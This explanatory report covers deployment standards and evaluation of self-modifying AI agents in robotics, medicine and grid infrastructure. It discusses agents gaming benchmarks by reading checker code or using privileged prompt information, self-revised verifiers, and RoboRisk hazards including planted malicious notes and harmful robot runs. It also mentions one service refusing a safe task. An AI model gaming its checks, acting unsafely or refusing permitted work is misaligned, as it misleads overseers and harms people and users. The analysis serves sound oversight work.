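# Deployment standards for self-modifying AI agents in robotics, medicine and critical infrastructure

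## What self-modifying agents are, and what has to be decided before they act

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that makes lasting changes to itself. It may retrain its own model, rewrite its own code, add to its memory, build new tools, or revise how it makes these changes. Researchers also call such systems self-evolving or self-improving agents. They are difficult to approve for work on a robot, in patient care, or in a power or water system, because safety testing ordinarily relies on the system staying the same afterward, and a self-modifying agent can change within days of passing its tests.

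No agreed standard covers these agents across all three sectors. Decision-makers have to combine their sector's law with technical standards, guidance and non-binding research proposals.

### The parts of an agent

An agent pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and choosing its next action. Its core is a model, usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on many learned numbers called weights. The software around the model, called the harness, consists of the model's instructions, its memory, the tools it can call and the code that turns its output into commands. Changing the harness alone can substantially affect how well an agent performs. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, froze the model that drove a simulated robot arm and let the agent rewrite only some of the text given to the model. In 99 held-out test episodes, the rewritten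 versions passed 18 to 42 more than the original.

On a robot, these parts run in a control loop that reads the sensors, chooses a command, sends it to the motors and repeats. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) separates this fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, from a slow loop, which takes hours to months and changes the system. The software doesn't change while the fast loop runs, so someone can inspect a change between updates, before it reaches the motors.

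*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) sets three conditions for self-evolution: the agent's own experience drives the update, the update has a persistent effect on behaviour, and the agent can explore or start learning on its own initiative. A robot that replans after dropping a cup but retains nothing from the episode has adapted without modifying itself, because the change does not persist. The survey adds that evolution without any human involvement is still an aspiration, so most real systems meet the third condition only partly. This hardly matters for approval, because an update that a person prompted or corrected still produces a system that nobody has tested.

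### Where a change can go

The same failure can lead to edits in quite different parts of a self-modifying agent. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. Its controller may never produce the right recovery motion, in which case retraining could help. The arm may mistake a light touch for a firm hold because its internal model of contact is wrong. It may have recovered from this failure before but stored nothing. Or it may keep choosing the wrong kind of repair, in which case the way it learns has to change.

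In *π\*0.6*, the robot company Physical Intelligence (2025) changed the weights of a robot's model using a method called RECAP. RECAP collects the robot's own runs and corrections from people, uses them to improve an estimate of how each action affects the outcome, and trains the model with that estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the robot's throughput and cut its failure rate by about half. The review *Physical AI* (2026) notes that RECAP gathers data in batches rather than changing the weights after every action, which leaves room for an independent check between updates.

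A self-modifying agent can change its code while its model's weights stay fixed. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a language model looked at images and records of each simulated attempt, then wrote a new controller program before the next attempt. The improvement came entirely from changes to the program.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of robots that modify their own memory and tools. PhysMem forms hypotheses about how objects behave, stores them, and adjusts its confidence in them as the robot works. Lifelong Robot Library Learning, which ran in simulation with human demonstrations and hints, groups similar robot programs, extracts a reusable skill from each group, and rewrites the older programs to call it. A single new skill can therefore alter many behaviours that already worked.

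Self-modification can also include changing the improvement procedure itself. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent is allowed to edit the code that trains the robot. To get a robot to put a pin into a hole with 4 mm of clearance, the agent read the literature, formed hypotheses, changed the training algorithm and judged each change by results on real robots. Luo and colleagues note that the agent could not edit the services that handled safety, resets and success checks. However, a badly specified check could still have favoured the wrong revision every time.

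### A notation for versions

Zhou and colleagues write the version of a robot that exists after $k$ rounds of work and improvement as

$$S_k = (\Theta_k, H_k, \Phi_k, D_k).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the weights of the models, $H$ the harness, $\Phi$ the improvement procedure and $D$ the stored experience and feedback. The procedure has three stages: *Adapt* edits the harness, *Train* updates the weights, and *Ver* evaluates each proposed change and accepts or rejects it. In the next round, the robot works and adds its new experience to $D_k$, which becomes $D_{k+1}$. The procedure $\Phi_k$ then takes the current weights, the current harness, its own current form and $D_{k+1}$, and returns version $k+1$ of the weights, harness and procedure.

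The procedure $\Phi_k$ is one of its own inputs, so a round can also rewrite the procedure, including its verifier, *Ver*. A verifier that graded its own revisions could end up meeting its own standard without getting any better. Zhou and colleagues therefore put an independent evaluator, $E$, outside the system. It runs a protected evaluation, which is a test whose tasks and scoring the procedure cannot read, train on or modify.

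A component belongs to $\Theta$ or $H$ if the robot uses it to carry out a task, and to $\Phi$ if the robot uses it only to make or judge changes. For example, a learned simulator is part of $\Theta$ if it helps the robot plan its next movement, but part of $\Phi$ if the robot only practises in it. An edit to $\Phi$ alone doesn't change the robot's current behaviour but can affect every later version, so an inspector who only watches the robot work will miss it.

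### Acceptance and release

An update is one lasting change that the agent makes, or proposes to make, to itself. A candidate is the version that would result from an update not yet accepted. Zhou and colleagues distinguish acceptance from release. Acceptance means keeping the update, so that later versions build on it. Release means permitting a version to operate physically, under specified conditions and with specified safeguards.

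Accepting a candidate and releasing it are separate decisions. A team may accept a candidate as the better starting point for further development and keep it in the simulator. It may also release a candidate for a few restricted trials to gather the evidence it needs to decide whether to accept it. Zhou and colleagues rule out treating a better score as permission to operate. Release needs evidence about the intended conditions and about the whole combination of parts: the model that chooses actions, the processing of sensor data, the command interface, the monitor and the backup controller.

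Yang and Xu observed the difference in their simulated arm. Their agent revised its own improvement method once, and the versions produced by the revised method scored higher on unseen tasks, though three runs per method were too few to tell whether the advantage was real. Those versions also touched the table in two test episodes, which versions from the original method never did. The revision failed a safety criterion that Yang and Xu had set in advance.

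### Why a physical system is harder to change safely

An agent that rewrites ordinary software can test and undo its changes more easily than one that controls a robot. It can run a test suite thousands of times and can usually restore a snapshot if a change turns out badly. A robot learns whether it succeeded from sensors, people or learned detectors, all of which make mistakes. Luo and colleagues warn that a wrong verdict can feed back into learning, so that the robot practises the mistake. The agent also misses some errors entirely. In Yang and Xu's tests, all seven table contacts came from improved versions and involved the same finger part, which sits 12 mm below the fingertip position that the robot's tools report. The agent could not observe this hazard, so it could not learn to avoid it. Yang and Xu conclude that the motion software has to enforce the clearance.

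Trials also use robot time, supervision and hardware, and a person may have to reset the scene after each one. Rejecting a candidate does not recover what its trials used, and Zhou and colleagues also count the physical risk of rejected trials, resets and recovery. Grippers wear and calibration shifts over time, so comparing last month's version with today's partly means comparing two slightly different robots. Restoring last month's code does not repair a crushed object or a bent gripper finger, and the old program then has to run on a body it was never tested with.

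Tests on recorded data can miss failures that occur on the physical device. *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to develop control policies for a motorised endoscope. One strategy joined two skills from existing recordings, steering towards an opening and then advancing through it. The logic appeared to work when the agent replayed the strategy on recorded data. On the physical device, all 16 attempts failed and ended in an emergency stop, typically after the instrument lunged forward within about 0.15 seconds. Replay could not have exposed the problem because the recordings contained no examples of the states that arise when the two skills drive one instrument together.

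### What exists in late 2026

Robots can improve from their own practice, as RECAP has shown on real hardware. Luo and colleagues consider these gains in task performance well established, and controlled experiments on physical robots support this. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, most humanoid systems run on models that their makers train in advance and then freeze.

Recursive self-improvement is a stronger claim. It means that a system improves its own method of improvement, and that the new method then produces better improvements than the old one did. Zhou and colleagues find no demonstration of it in the physical systems they survey. Luo and colleagues, using somewhat different criteria, examine fifteen robot systems that use the term in their papers, names or project materials and find that none establishes it. PhysEvo comes closest in mechanism, because its supervising agent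 revises its own diagnostic tools. It succeeded in 21 of 25 trials on a real robot arm, but nobody has run the same system with those tools frozen, so how much the self-revision contributed is unknown.

Researchers have run that kind of control on purely digital systems. HyperAgents were tasked with designing rewards, the scoring rules from which a robot learns, for a simulated four-legged robot. Their median score was 0.372 when they could revise the component that improves them and 0.213 when that component stayed fixed. The lack of physical evidence may therefore reflect the cost of trials as much as any limit on the method. It also gives an approver little reassurance, because ordinary, non-recursive self-modification is enough to make the system that acts differ from the one that was tested.

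In medicine, the gap between ambition and practice is wider. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) review work on medical agents, mainly for imaging, published up to June 2026. They call clinical self-evolution an "aspirational frontier" and find no current system that fully achieves autonomous operation, which they define as carrying out whole clinical workflows with minimal human oversight. EndoRSI is closer than most systems to a self-modifying medical robot, but it has worked on artificial models and pig tissue, not on patients. People authorised each policy before it ran. Over four generations, its success at inserting the endoscope in the artificial model rose from 2 of 21 attempts to 17 of 21. Ng and colleagues also changed instructions and execution settings over those generations, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to what the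 agent learned from its failures. In a later test on pig tissue, the final policy succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts, while an experienced and a novice human operator each succeeded in all 21.

Little is publicly documented about self-modifying agents in power, water and other infrastructure, and most of it concerns electricity. The clearest example is *PFAgent* (2026), which runs power-flow studies in a grid simulator. It uses failed checks and failed user sessions to update its own prompts and rules, with human judgment in the process. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes an agent for assessing new grid connections, says language-model agents for power system operations are at "an early stage of development". The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) ranks self-evolution as the highest of five capability levels, above the coordination of several industrial processes.

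The US Department of Energy nevertheless funds AI tools for managing the grid and supporting its operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). ControlRooms sells agents that detect faults in chemical and energy plants and help staff resolve them, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. Tools that assist operators are very different from an agent that rewrites itself while controlling a substation, but their advice can also do damage. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives the example of a misreported voltage limit that carries over into a decision about which generators to run.

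### An invented example: the warehouse arm

In this invented example, a warehouse robot arm works near people and makes 2,000 picks a day. Its coding agent proposes a new version that solves 470 of 500 simulated tasks, compared with 450 for the current version. The new version fixes 30 of the current version's failures but breaks 10 tasks that used to work. It has made 300 real picks, 15% of one day's work, without harming anyone.

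The operator has to decide whether to accept the candidate as the basis for later versions and, separately, whether to release it. For release, the operator has to decide which people the arm may work near, at what speeds and with what loads, and which runtime guard to use. A runtime guard is a mechanism outside the agent that blocks or replaces unsafe commands. Machinery law may add other conditions. The gain of 20 tasks is mostly relevant to acceptance, because it counts completed picks, and an arm can complete a pick even if it strikes someone's hand on the way.

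## Judging what a benchmark score shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The warehouse arm's benchmark score of 470 out of 500 estimates how often this version would complete tasks from the same simulator, as judged by the same checker. The operator wants to know how the arm will perform with real boxes, next to real people, after its next update. A high score may not predict this for several reasons, some of which researchers have measured.

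### Tuning to the test

A self-modifying agent gets better at whatever its feedback measures. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of model and harness on 51 robotics-engineering tasks. In one group of tasks, the agent had four hours to train a model that controls a simulated robot arm, and during that time it could submit its work to an evaluation service for a score.

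The service helped, as the agent's final version beat the first one it had sent for scoring in 29 of 36 sessions. When the agent could practise on the test tasks, its development and official scores differed by no more than 5 points out of 100. Other official tests added disturbances that the agent had never seen, and scores fell by 19 points on LIBERO and 41 on RoboTwin, two older collections of simulated robot-arm tasks. Several agents made up their own disturbances for practice, but none eliminated the drop.

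Some of that loss probably occurred because disturbed scenes are harder, not because of tuning. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) puts the results of 44 robot control systems on four simulation benchmarks onto one scale. In all 69 cases where the same task existed with and without randomised scenes, the randomised version was harder. On RoboTwin 2.0, the typical effect would cut a 50% success rate to 8%. A fall of 41 points is therefore roughly what a change of scene causes anyway, and it isn't evidence that the agents gamed anything. An approver would still have seen only the development score and had no warning of the drop.

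Long tuning doesn't always inflate a score. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team of coding agents rewrote a robot controller over 50 rounds. The resulting controller scored 62.6 on the arrangements of objects that the agents had practised on and 62.1 on arrangements that only the human operator could run. The agents never saw the held-out scores, and the operator had removed other teams' code from their machines. But the held-out arrangements covered the same 42 tasks, so the 62.1 is good evidence of performance on new arrangements of familiar tasks but weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar tasks. Much the same explanation applies to the 5-point agreement in RLE-Bench.

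A control system can also be very good at one benchmark and mediocre elsewhere, so a single high score can give a misleading impression of its general capability. OpenVLA-OFT, a robot model that its developers fine-tune separately for each benchmark, succeeds in 97% of trials on LIBERO, but Yang and colleagues rank it 38th of 44 in general capability.

### Information that a working robot would not have

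The 42 tasks in *Evolving Agent Teams* come from *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark which tests two-armed robots and has a public leaderboard. When the RoboDojo team examined the top entries from AI agents, it found that their prompts included help a robot at work would not get. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompts contained guides to solving particular tasks, the tolerances that the checker applied, fixed coordinates for targets, and scoring tables. The warehouse arm has to find every box with its cameras, so a score earned with the targets' coordinates supplied would leave out a large part of its job.

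On 14 November 2026, RoboDojo published rules for its agent track. It now lists entries that deviate from those rules with an asterisk and no rank.

Extra information is less of a problem when the developers disclose it, because readers can then discount the score. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) states that its agent received the public scoring rubric, a picture of each finished task and, for two of seven tasks, a summary of the official task code without its numeric thresholds. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a household-robot competition, allows entrants to train with privileged information from the simulator. Under its *Evaluation and Rules*, however, the robot may use only its own cameras, depth sensors and joint sensors during evaluation.

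*Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used the RoboDojo tasks to test how much an agent can gain from reading the scoring rules. One language model controlled the robot, and a second turned its successes and failures into a library of reusable skills and notes. In one version, the second model learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. In the other, it could also read the checker's code and see partial scores. Both versions had five rounds of practice on each task and were then tested on 20 new arrangements.

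Reading the checker raised the success rate on 16 tasks where the checker's criteria differed from the instruction. In one of these, the robot is told to press buttons by number, but the checker also requires it to press the blue button exactly twice, between two groups of red presses, which the instruction never mentions. Across the 16 tasks, the version that could read the checker succeeded in 51.6% of attempts and the other version in 27.8%. Huang and colleagues then rewrote the criteria to match the instructions and judged the same recorded attempts again. The success rates became 45.0% and 47.2%, so the whole lead had come from satisfying the original checker. On nine further tasks, where the criteria and the instruction already agreed, reading the checker brought no clear advantage either (80.6% with it, 83.3% without).

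Huang and colleagues wrote the new criteria themselves, which is open to objection, but they checked by hand every attempt whose verdict changed and found no errors in the new verdicts. They also concede that some of the hidden requirements, such as returning both arms to their starting position, are legitimate knowledge about the task. Their remedy is to put such requirements in the instruction, as a warehouse manager would for a new employee.

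Checkers can also be too lenient. In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, the robot should shake a bottle horizontally, but the checker counts the task as a success once the robot has lifted the bottle. An agent that revises itself against such a checker can pass without learning to shake the bottle. An agent that can read its verifier may gain 20 points without doing the job any better, which is the practical reason to protect the evaluation. Many simulators also pause while the model computes its next action, so slowness doesn't lower an agent's score.

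### Success that ignores harm

Most robot benchmarks check whether an object ended up in the right place, but they usually don't record what the arm passed over on the way. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called RoboRisk to measure this. It has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm, all containing a hazard. Some instructions are themselves dangerous, such as putting a phone into water. Other tasks have an ordinary goal with a laptop in the way, a cat that jumps into the target basket, a note on the table with a malicious instruction, or a fact from earlier in the conversation (an allergy, a hot pan) that the robot has to remember.

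People judged every run and counted it as harmful if it caused harm or created a clear danger of it, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand. Without added safeguards, all six frontier models had harmful runs, at rates from 9% to 77%. The 9% comes from simulation, where Gemini 4 Argon did 276 runs. The 77% comes from the physical arm, where 10 of Grok 4.7's 13 runs were harmful, partly because of unsteady movement rather than bad judgment. Because every task contains a hazard, neither figure is an estimate of how often these models would cause harm in an ordinary working day.

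The results show that a capable model can still act unsafely. GPT-6 Astra was one of the two leading models on RLE-Bench, but on RoboRisk it harmed or endangered something in 11% of simulated runs and in 2 of 13 physical ones. In one physical run, it carried a cup of milk over a power strip on the way to the correct basket. A checker that tested only the cup's final position would have recorded a success.

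An approver needs both the rate of harm and the rate of safe success, because a robot that does nothing causes no harm. RoboRisk reports both rates for this reason. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but completed only 28% of them safely. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it would not carry out a safe instruction to place a plate.

Ma and colleagues found a related weakness when they asked agents to design a mobile base that could carry any of several robot arms. The instructions listed stability as a requirement. Most designs passed the structural checks, but none of the nine models received any credit for static stability with the least favourable arm mounted. The agents had met the requirements they could check but missed what would happen under load.

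### How many harmless trials are enough

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues repeated their physical tests with a safety guard called LEASH, which reviews the robot's actions before they happen. With the guard in place, four of the five models they tested on the arm caused no harm in 13 runs each. That is encouraging, but 13 runs are too few to rule out rare harm.

Suppose that each run has the same unknown probability $p$ of causing harm, and that the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances in the next. The probability of $n$ harmless runs in a row is then

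$$(1-p)^n.$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record of that length would still occur 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works well when $n$ is above about 30. For 13 runs the exact formula gives 21%, so 13 harmless runs cannot rule out that a system causes harm in one run out of five.

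The warehouse arm has made 300 harmless picks. The upper bound on its rate of harmful picks is about 1%, which would mean 20 harmful picks a day at 2,000 picks a day. The true rate may be far lower, perhaps zero, but 300 picks alone aren't enough to show that.

| Harmless picks in a row | 95% upper bound per pick | Harmful events a day at that bound | Time needed at 2,000 picks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
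| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 15% of a day |
| 2,000 | 1 in 670 | 3 | 1 day |
| 14,000 | 1 in 4,700 | 0.4 | 1 week |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1,500 days |

The arm would have to make about three million picks without a harmful event to show that the rate of such events is below one in a million. That would take about 1,500 days, or four years. A single harmful event would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million picks.

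Self-modification makes this much harder because the count applies to only one version, and an update that could affect safety may restart it at zero. If an agent updates itself every week and each version makes 14,000 picks, then even with a perfect record the bound never falls below about 1 in 4,700, or three harmful events a week. Changing the interval doesn't help, because however long a version runs without harm, its own record can't rule out up to about three harmful events in the next period of the same length.

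A larger fleet speeds up the count. A hundred identical arms would reach three million picks in 15 days, provided they all ran the same version, but they would also expose a hundred workplaces to a version that nobody had yet shown to be safe.

Assuming that picks are independent usually makes the result look better than it is. Failures cluster, because the same shiny packaging or low sun can make the arm fail many times in a row. If the 300 picks came in 30 batches of ten nearly identical boxes, and every pick in a batch would have gone the same way, the operator really has 30 trials, and the upper bound rises to nearly 10%. The bound also applies only within the operating envelope, meaning the conditions for which someone has gathered safety evidence. Three hundred picks on a quiet morning are no evidence about a night shift with temporary staff. The count also leaves out any harm that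 goes undetected. For example, a log based on the reports of Yang and Xu's simulated arm would have missed its contacts with the table.

Approval doesn't have to wait four years, but the case for a very low rate of harm can't rest only on counting harmless trials of the latest version. Lower speeds and forces can reduce the damage from each failure. Engineers can also test a separate guard once and reuse the results after each update, as long as the agent can't change the guard and the updates don't alter the conditions it relies on.

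### From medical tests to patients and hospitals

In medicine, testing needs to include the person who uses the system. The most direct evidence comes from *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment led by researchers at Oxford. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants worked with one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever source they liked.

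Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People working with the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. Participants often left out important details, and they did not always adopt the right condition when a model suggested it. Conversations with simulated patients, which developers often use as a cheap substitute for people, did not predict these failures.

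The models in the experiment already recognised the conditions 95% of the time, so better medical knowledge could have added at most five percentage points. The loss happened in the conversations between the models and the participants. The experiment is limited because its participants were reading about invented illnesses, not suffering from them, and its models date from 2024. Today's models are far stronger and may well ask better questions, but finding out requires testing them with people.

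Performance can also drop when a system moves from its developer's data to a hospital's. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a tool from the software company Epic that hundreds of US hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. It measured the probability that the tool would score a randomly chosen stay with sepsis above one without it, where 50% is no better than chance. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the study found 63%.

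At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, its sepsis tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap between these results and the developer's figure, but a hospital that relied on that figure would still have expected a much better tool.

This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in use and those in its training or testing. In their survey of medical agents, Zhu and colleagues list drift across hospitals and scanners among the things that accuracy scores on fixed data never show, along with limits on time and cost and the need to audit every action. The sepsis tool stayed the same while the researchers studied it, so a hospital could validate such a tool locally and rely on the result for some time. If the tool rewrote itself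 every month, the hospital would have to check each time whether its last validation still applied.

### Emergencies that exist mostly in simulation

Robot developers can compare simulated results with those from the real machine, and the two sometimes differ unexpectedly. On RoboRisk, the simulator made GPT-6 Astra and a related OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, look more useful around people than they were. They rarely declined simulated tasks that involved people, but on the physical arm, neither they nor two other leading models safely moved a cleaver around a person's hand or handed someone a small knife. In many trials, the robot did not begin the movement.

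The operator of a power grid or chemical plant can seldom make this comparison for the events that matter most. A grid operator can't disconnect several transmission lines at the height of summer to test an agent, because a wrong response could black out a region. A plant operator can't set off a runaway reaction. Historical records are of limited help because severe emergencies are few and differ from one another, and the grid has changed since many of them as solar and wind power have replaced older generators. The records also cover only the results of the operators' decisions, so they can't show what an agent's decisions would have led to.

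Most evidence about rare emergencies therefore has to come from simulation, and a simulator includes only the behaviour its builders knew about and modelled. The blackout of 10 August 1996 in western North America, which cut power to about 7.5 million customers, is the classic example of this problem. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, fed the day's events into the standard computer model of the grid. The simulated power swings died away and the system remained stable, whereas the real swings had grown until the grid broke apart. The model reproduced the blackout only after the engineers corrected how it represented generator controls, customer demand and a long direct-current line.

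A self-modifying agent that practises in a simulator may come to rely on the simulator's errors and still score well when tested in it. To make the test more independent, engineers can keep a second simulator, built by other people, for testing only, and check both simulators against recordings of past disturbances. They can also connect the real control equipment to a simulated grid, which exposes faults in the equipment and its timing but not errors in the grid model. The small disturbances that happen every week provide a further check, but a model that reproduces them accurately can still be wrong about large ones.

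### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still indispensable, mostly because they are cheap. *Evolving Agent Teams* spent $472 on the models that revised its controller over 50 rounds, not counting the model calls the controller made while running. Developers can also reject a candidate that drops one simulated box in five before it works near people. A bad score is often more useful than a good one, since failing a simple, relevant task is reason enough to stop. Someone should still look at the failures, because a robot in the button task could follow the instruction exactly and still fail.

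Despite the failures above, scores are useful for comparing systems, and a system's results on some benchmarks help predict its results on another. Yang and colleagues hid each control system's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on the others. Their predictions of the average score were off by 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 points when they used the other systems' average on the same tasks. Given two systems, their method picked the better one in 71% to 85% of cases. However, the links between benchmarks for one-armed and two-armed robots were weak. All four benchmarks are also simulated, so the study doesn't show whether the ranking holds on real machines.

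Outside robotics, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents. It finds recurring problems with how benchmarks measure ability, but also substantial and credible progress in choosing tools, navigating websites on short tasks and writing narrowly defined code. It warns that an agent that can do each step of a job may still fail at the whole job. An approver should therefore want at least some tests that last as long as a real shift or patient's case.

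The benchmarks in Yang and colleagues' study that were hard at release stopped separating the best systems after 7 to 21 months, except for RoboDojo, which the study expects to keep doing so until about September 2027. The best robot-trained system on RoboDojo scores 42%, while Anthropic reports 65% for its general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2. A test set also becomes less useful when a team repeatedly uses it to choose among candidates.

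Several of the weaknesses have known remedies. RoboDojo ranks entries on public arrangements, so that others can reproduce the results, and uses hidden arrangements as a consistency check. It treats a result as verified only if the entrant supplies the model, code and settings. *RoboColiseum* (2026), another robot benchmark, generates a new hidden test set for each submission. The hidden score doesn't count towards the ranking, but a large gap between it and the official score suggests that the entry is overfitted to the test. Human reviewers also check entries for the use of privileged information and exploits. Nobody has yet measured how much cheating these safeguards catch. Counting harmful runs as well, as RoboRisk does, takes more labour because people have to watch what happened, but it is worth the effort for work near people or patients.

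### Questions to put to a score

Anyone who receives a benchmark score as evidence for a self-modifying agent can ask the developer:

- Exactly which version earned the score, and what has changed in its weights, code, memory or tools since then?
- What did the agent know about the tasks and the scoring rules, both while it was improving itself and during the test? Would it have the same information at work?
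- In what ways did the test differ from the agent's practice: new arrangements of objects, new tasks, new disturbances, or a different hospital or site?
- Could a run count as a success even though the agent had hurt someone, broken something or come close to doing so?
- Who judged the runs, and could the agent read or influence the judge?
- How many independent trials were there, under which conditions, and what rate of harm do they still leave possible?
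- Which parts of the evidence come from the physical machine, real users or the hospital's own patients, and which only from simulation?
- If the emergencies exist only in a simulator, which real events has anyone checked it against?

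## Testing whether the agent understands cause and effect

A self-modifying agent relies on two kinds of causal claim. When it acts, it predicts what the action will do, for example that a push will slide a box forward or that a drug will lower a patient's risk of dying. When it keeps an update, it relies on the claim that the update caused the better score. An agent can be right about one and wrong about the other, so they need separate tests. Suppose the warehouse arm drops fewer boxes in the week after an update, but the warehouse also switched from shiny to matte packaging that week. The update may have contributed nothing, even if the arm predicts the results of its grasps very well.

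### Association, intervention and counterfactual

An association is a pattern in data, such as how often patients who received a drug die. An intervention sets something deliberately, as when a hospital gives every patient the drug, and its effect is how many would die as a result. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a past case if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

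*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses the standard notation for observation and intervention. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of outcome $Y$ among cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is its probability when someone forces $X$ to equal $x$. For robots, *WhatIf* (2026) breaks a counterfactual into three steps. If a warehouse arm has dropped a box, the first step is to infer how heavy and smooth the box was from the way it slipped. The second is to assume a firmer grip and leave everything else, including the box's weight and surface, unchanged. The third is to predict the result.

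Ordinary records show associations directly, but they can mislead about the effects of interventions when something else, called a confounder, influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

In this invented example, a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same disease. Doctors gave a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
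|---|---|---|
| Severe | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Mild | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

The drug goes with fewer deaths among severe patients and among mild ones, yet the bottom row makes it look deadly. The reason is that 80% of the treated patients were severe, compared with 20% of the untreated. To estimate what the drug does, the hospital has to give both groups the same mix of severity:

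$$P(\text{death} \mid do(t)) = \sum_s P(\text{death} \mid t, s)\,P(s).$$

Here $t$ is the treatment and $s$ the severity. The formula weights each death rate by $P(s)$, the share of patients with that severity in the whole population. The raw figure weights it by the share among those who received treatment $t$. Once the hospital decides the treatment itself, severity no longer affects who gets the drug, so the population share is the right weight. Half of these patients are severe, which gives

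$$0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 22.5\%$$

with the drug and

$$0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 30\%$$

without it. An agent that rewrote its treatment rule from the raw record would withhold the drug. Among the next 2,000 such patients, about 600 would die, compared with 510 under the doctors' old practice and 450 if everyone received the drug.

The calculation assumes that severity is the only confounder and that the hospital recorded it correctly. If doctors also avoided giving the drug to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded that, the adjusted figures could be wrong too. Plečko (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, presents evidence that intensive care records leave out factors that affect both treatment and outcome. Plečko's remedy is to show clinicians pairs of similar patients and ask why they would treat them differently. *Causal Machine Learning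 Is Not a Panacea* (2026) lists further conditions, including overlap, which means that each kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving either treatment.

A model trained on patient records can learn associations that reflect why doctors prescribe a drug rather than what the drug does. *FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) presents a small model that continues a patient's record event by event. For each comparison, they made two copies of 500 patients' histories, inserted a different drug into each copy, and checked the model's continuations against the drugs' known effects. In four of ten comparisons, the model reproduced a real effect, such as steroids raising blood glucose. In four others, its result was wrong. For example, it predicted that insulin would raise blood glucose, probably because doctors prescribe insulin to patients whose glucose is high.

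In the remaining two comparisons, the model matched known patterns of treatment. For example, it generated more deaths among patients given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, because doctors give these drugs to the sickest patients. Sainsbury and colleagues count this as a correct association. An agent that mistook this association for an effect of the drug would withhold vasopressors from people who need them.

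### When the agent's decisions become its training data

An agent that keeps learning also changes the records it learns from. If the agent in the invented example stopped giving the drug, the next year's records would contain no treated patients, so the adjustment formula would have no death rate for treatment. The agent couldn't discover its mistake from those records.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that such a mistake can even look like success. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment, but fast-growing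 tumours are the ones that respond best to radiotherapy.

In a hypothetical example, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survive for six months with radiotherapy, but only 20% of fast-tumour patients survive that long without it. Using the model to withhold radiotherapy from fast-tumour patients therefore widens the survival gap between the groups from 20 to 40 percentage points. The model then separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because withholding treatment has killed some of the patients it predicted would die. An agent that retrained on the new records would find even stronger grounds for withholding treatment.

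*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. If a model's predictions keep stem-cell transplant patients from receiving ECMO, doctors may never notice that better machines have made it worthwhile for those patients.

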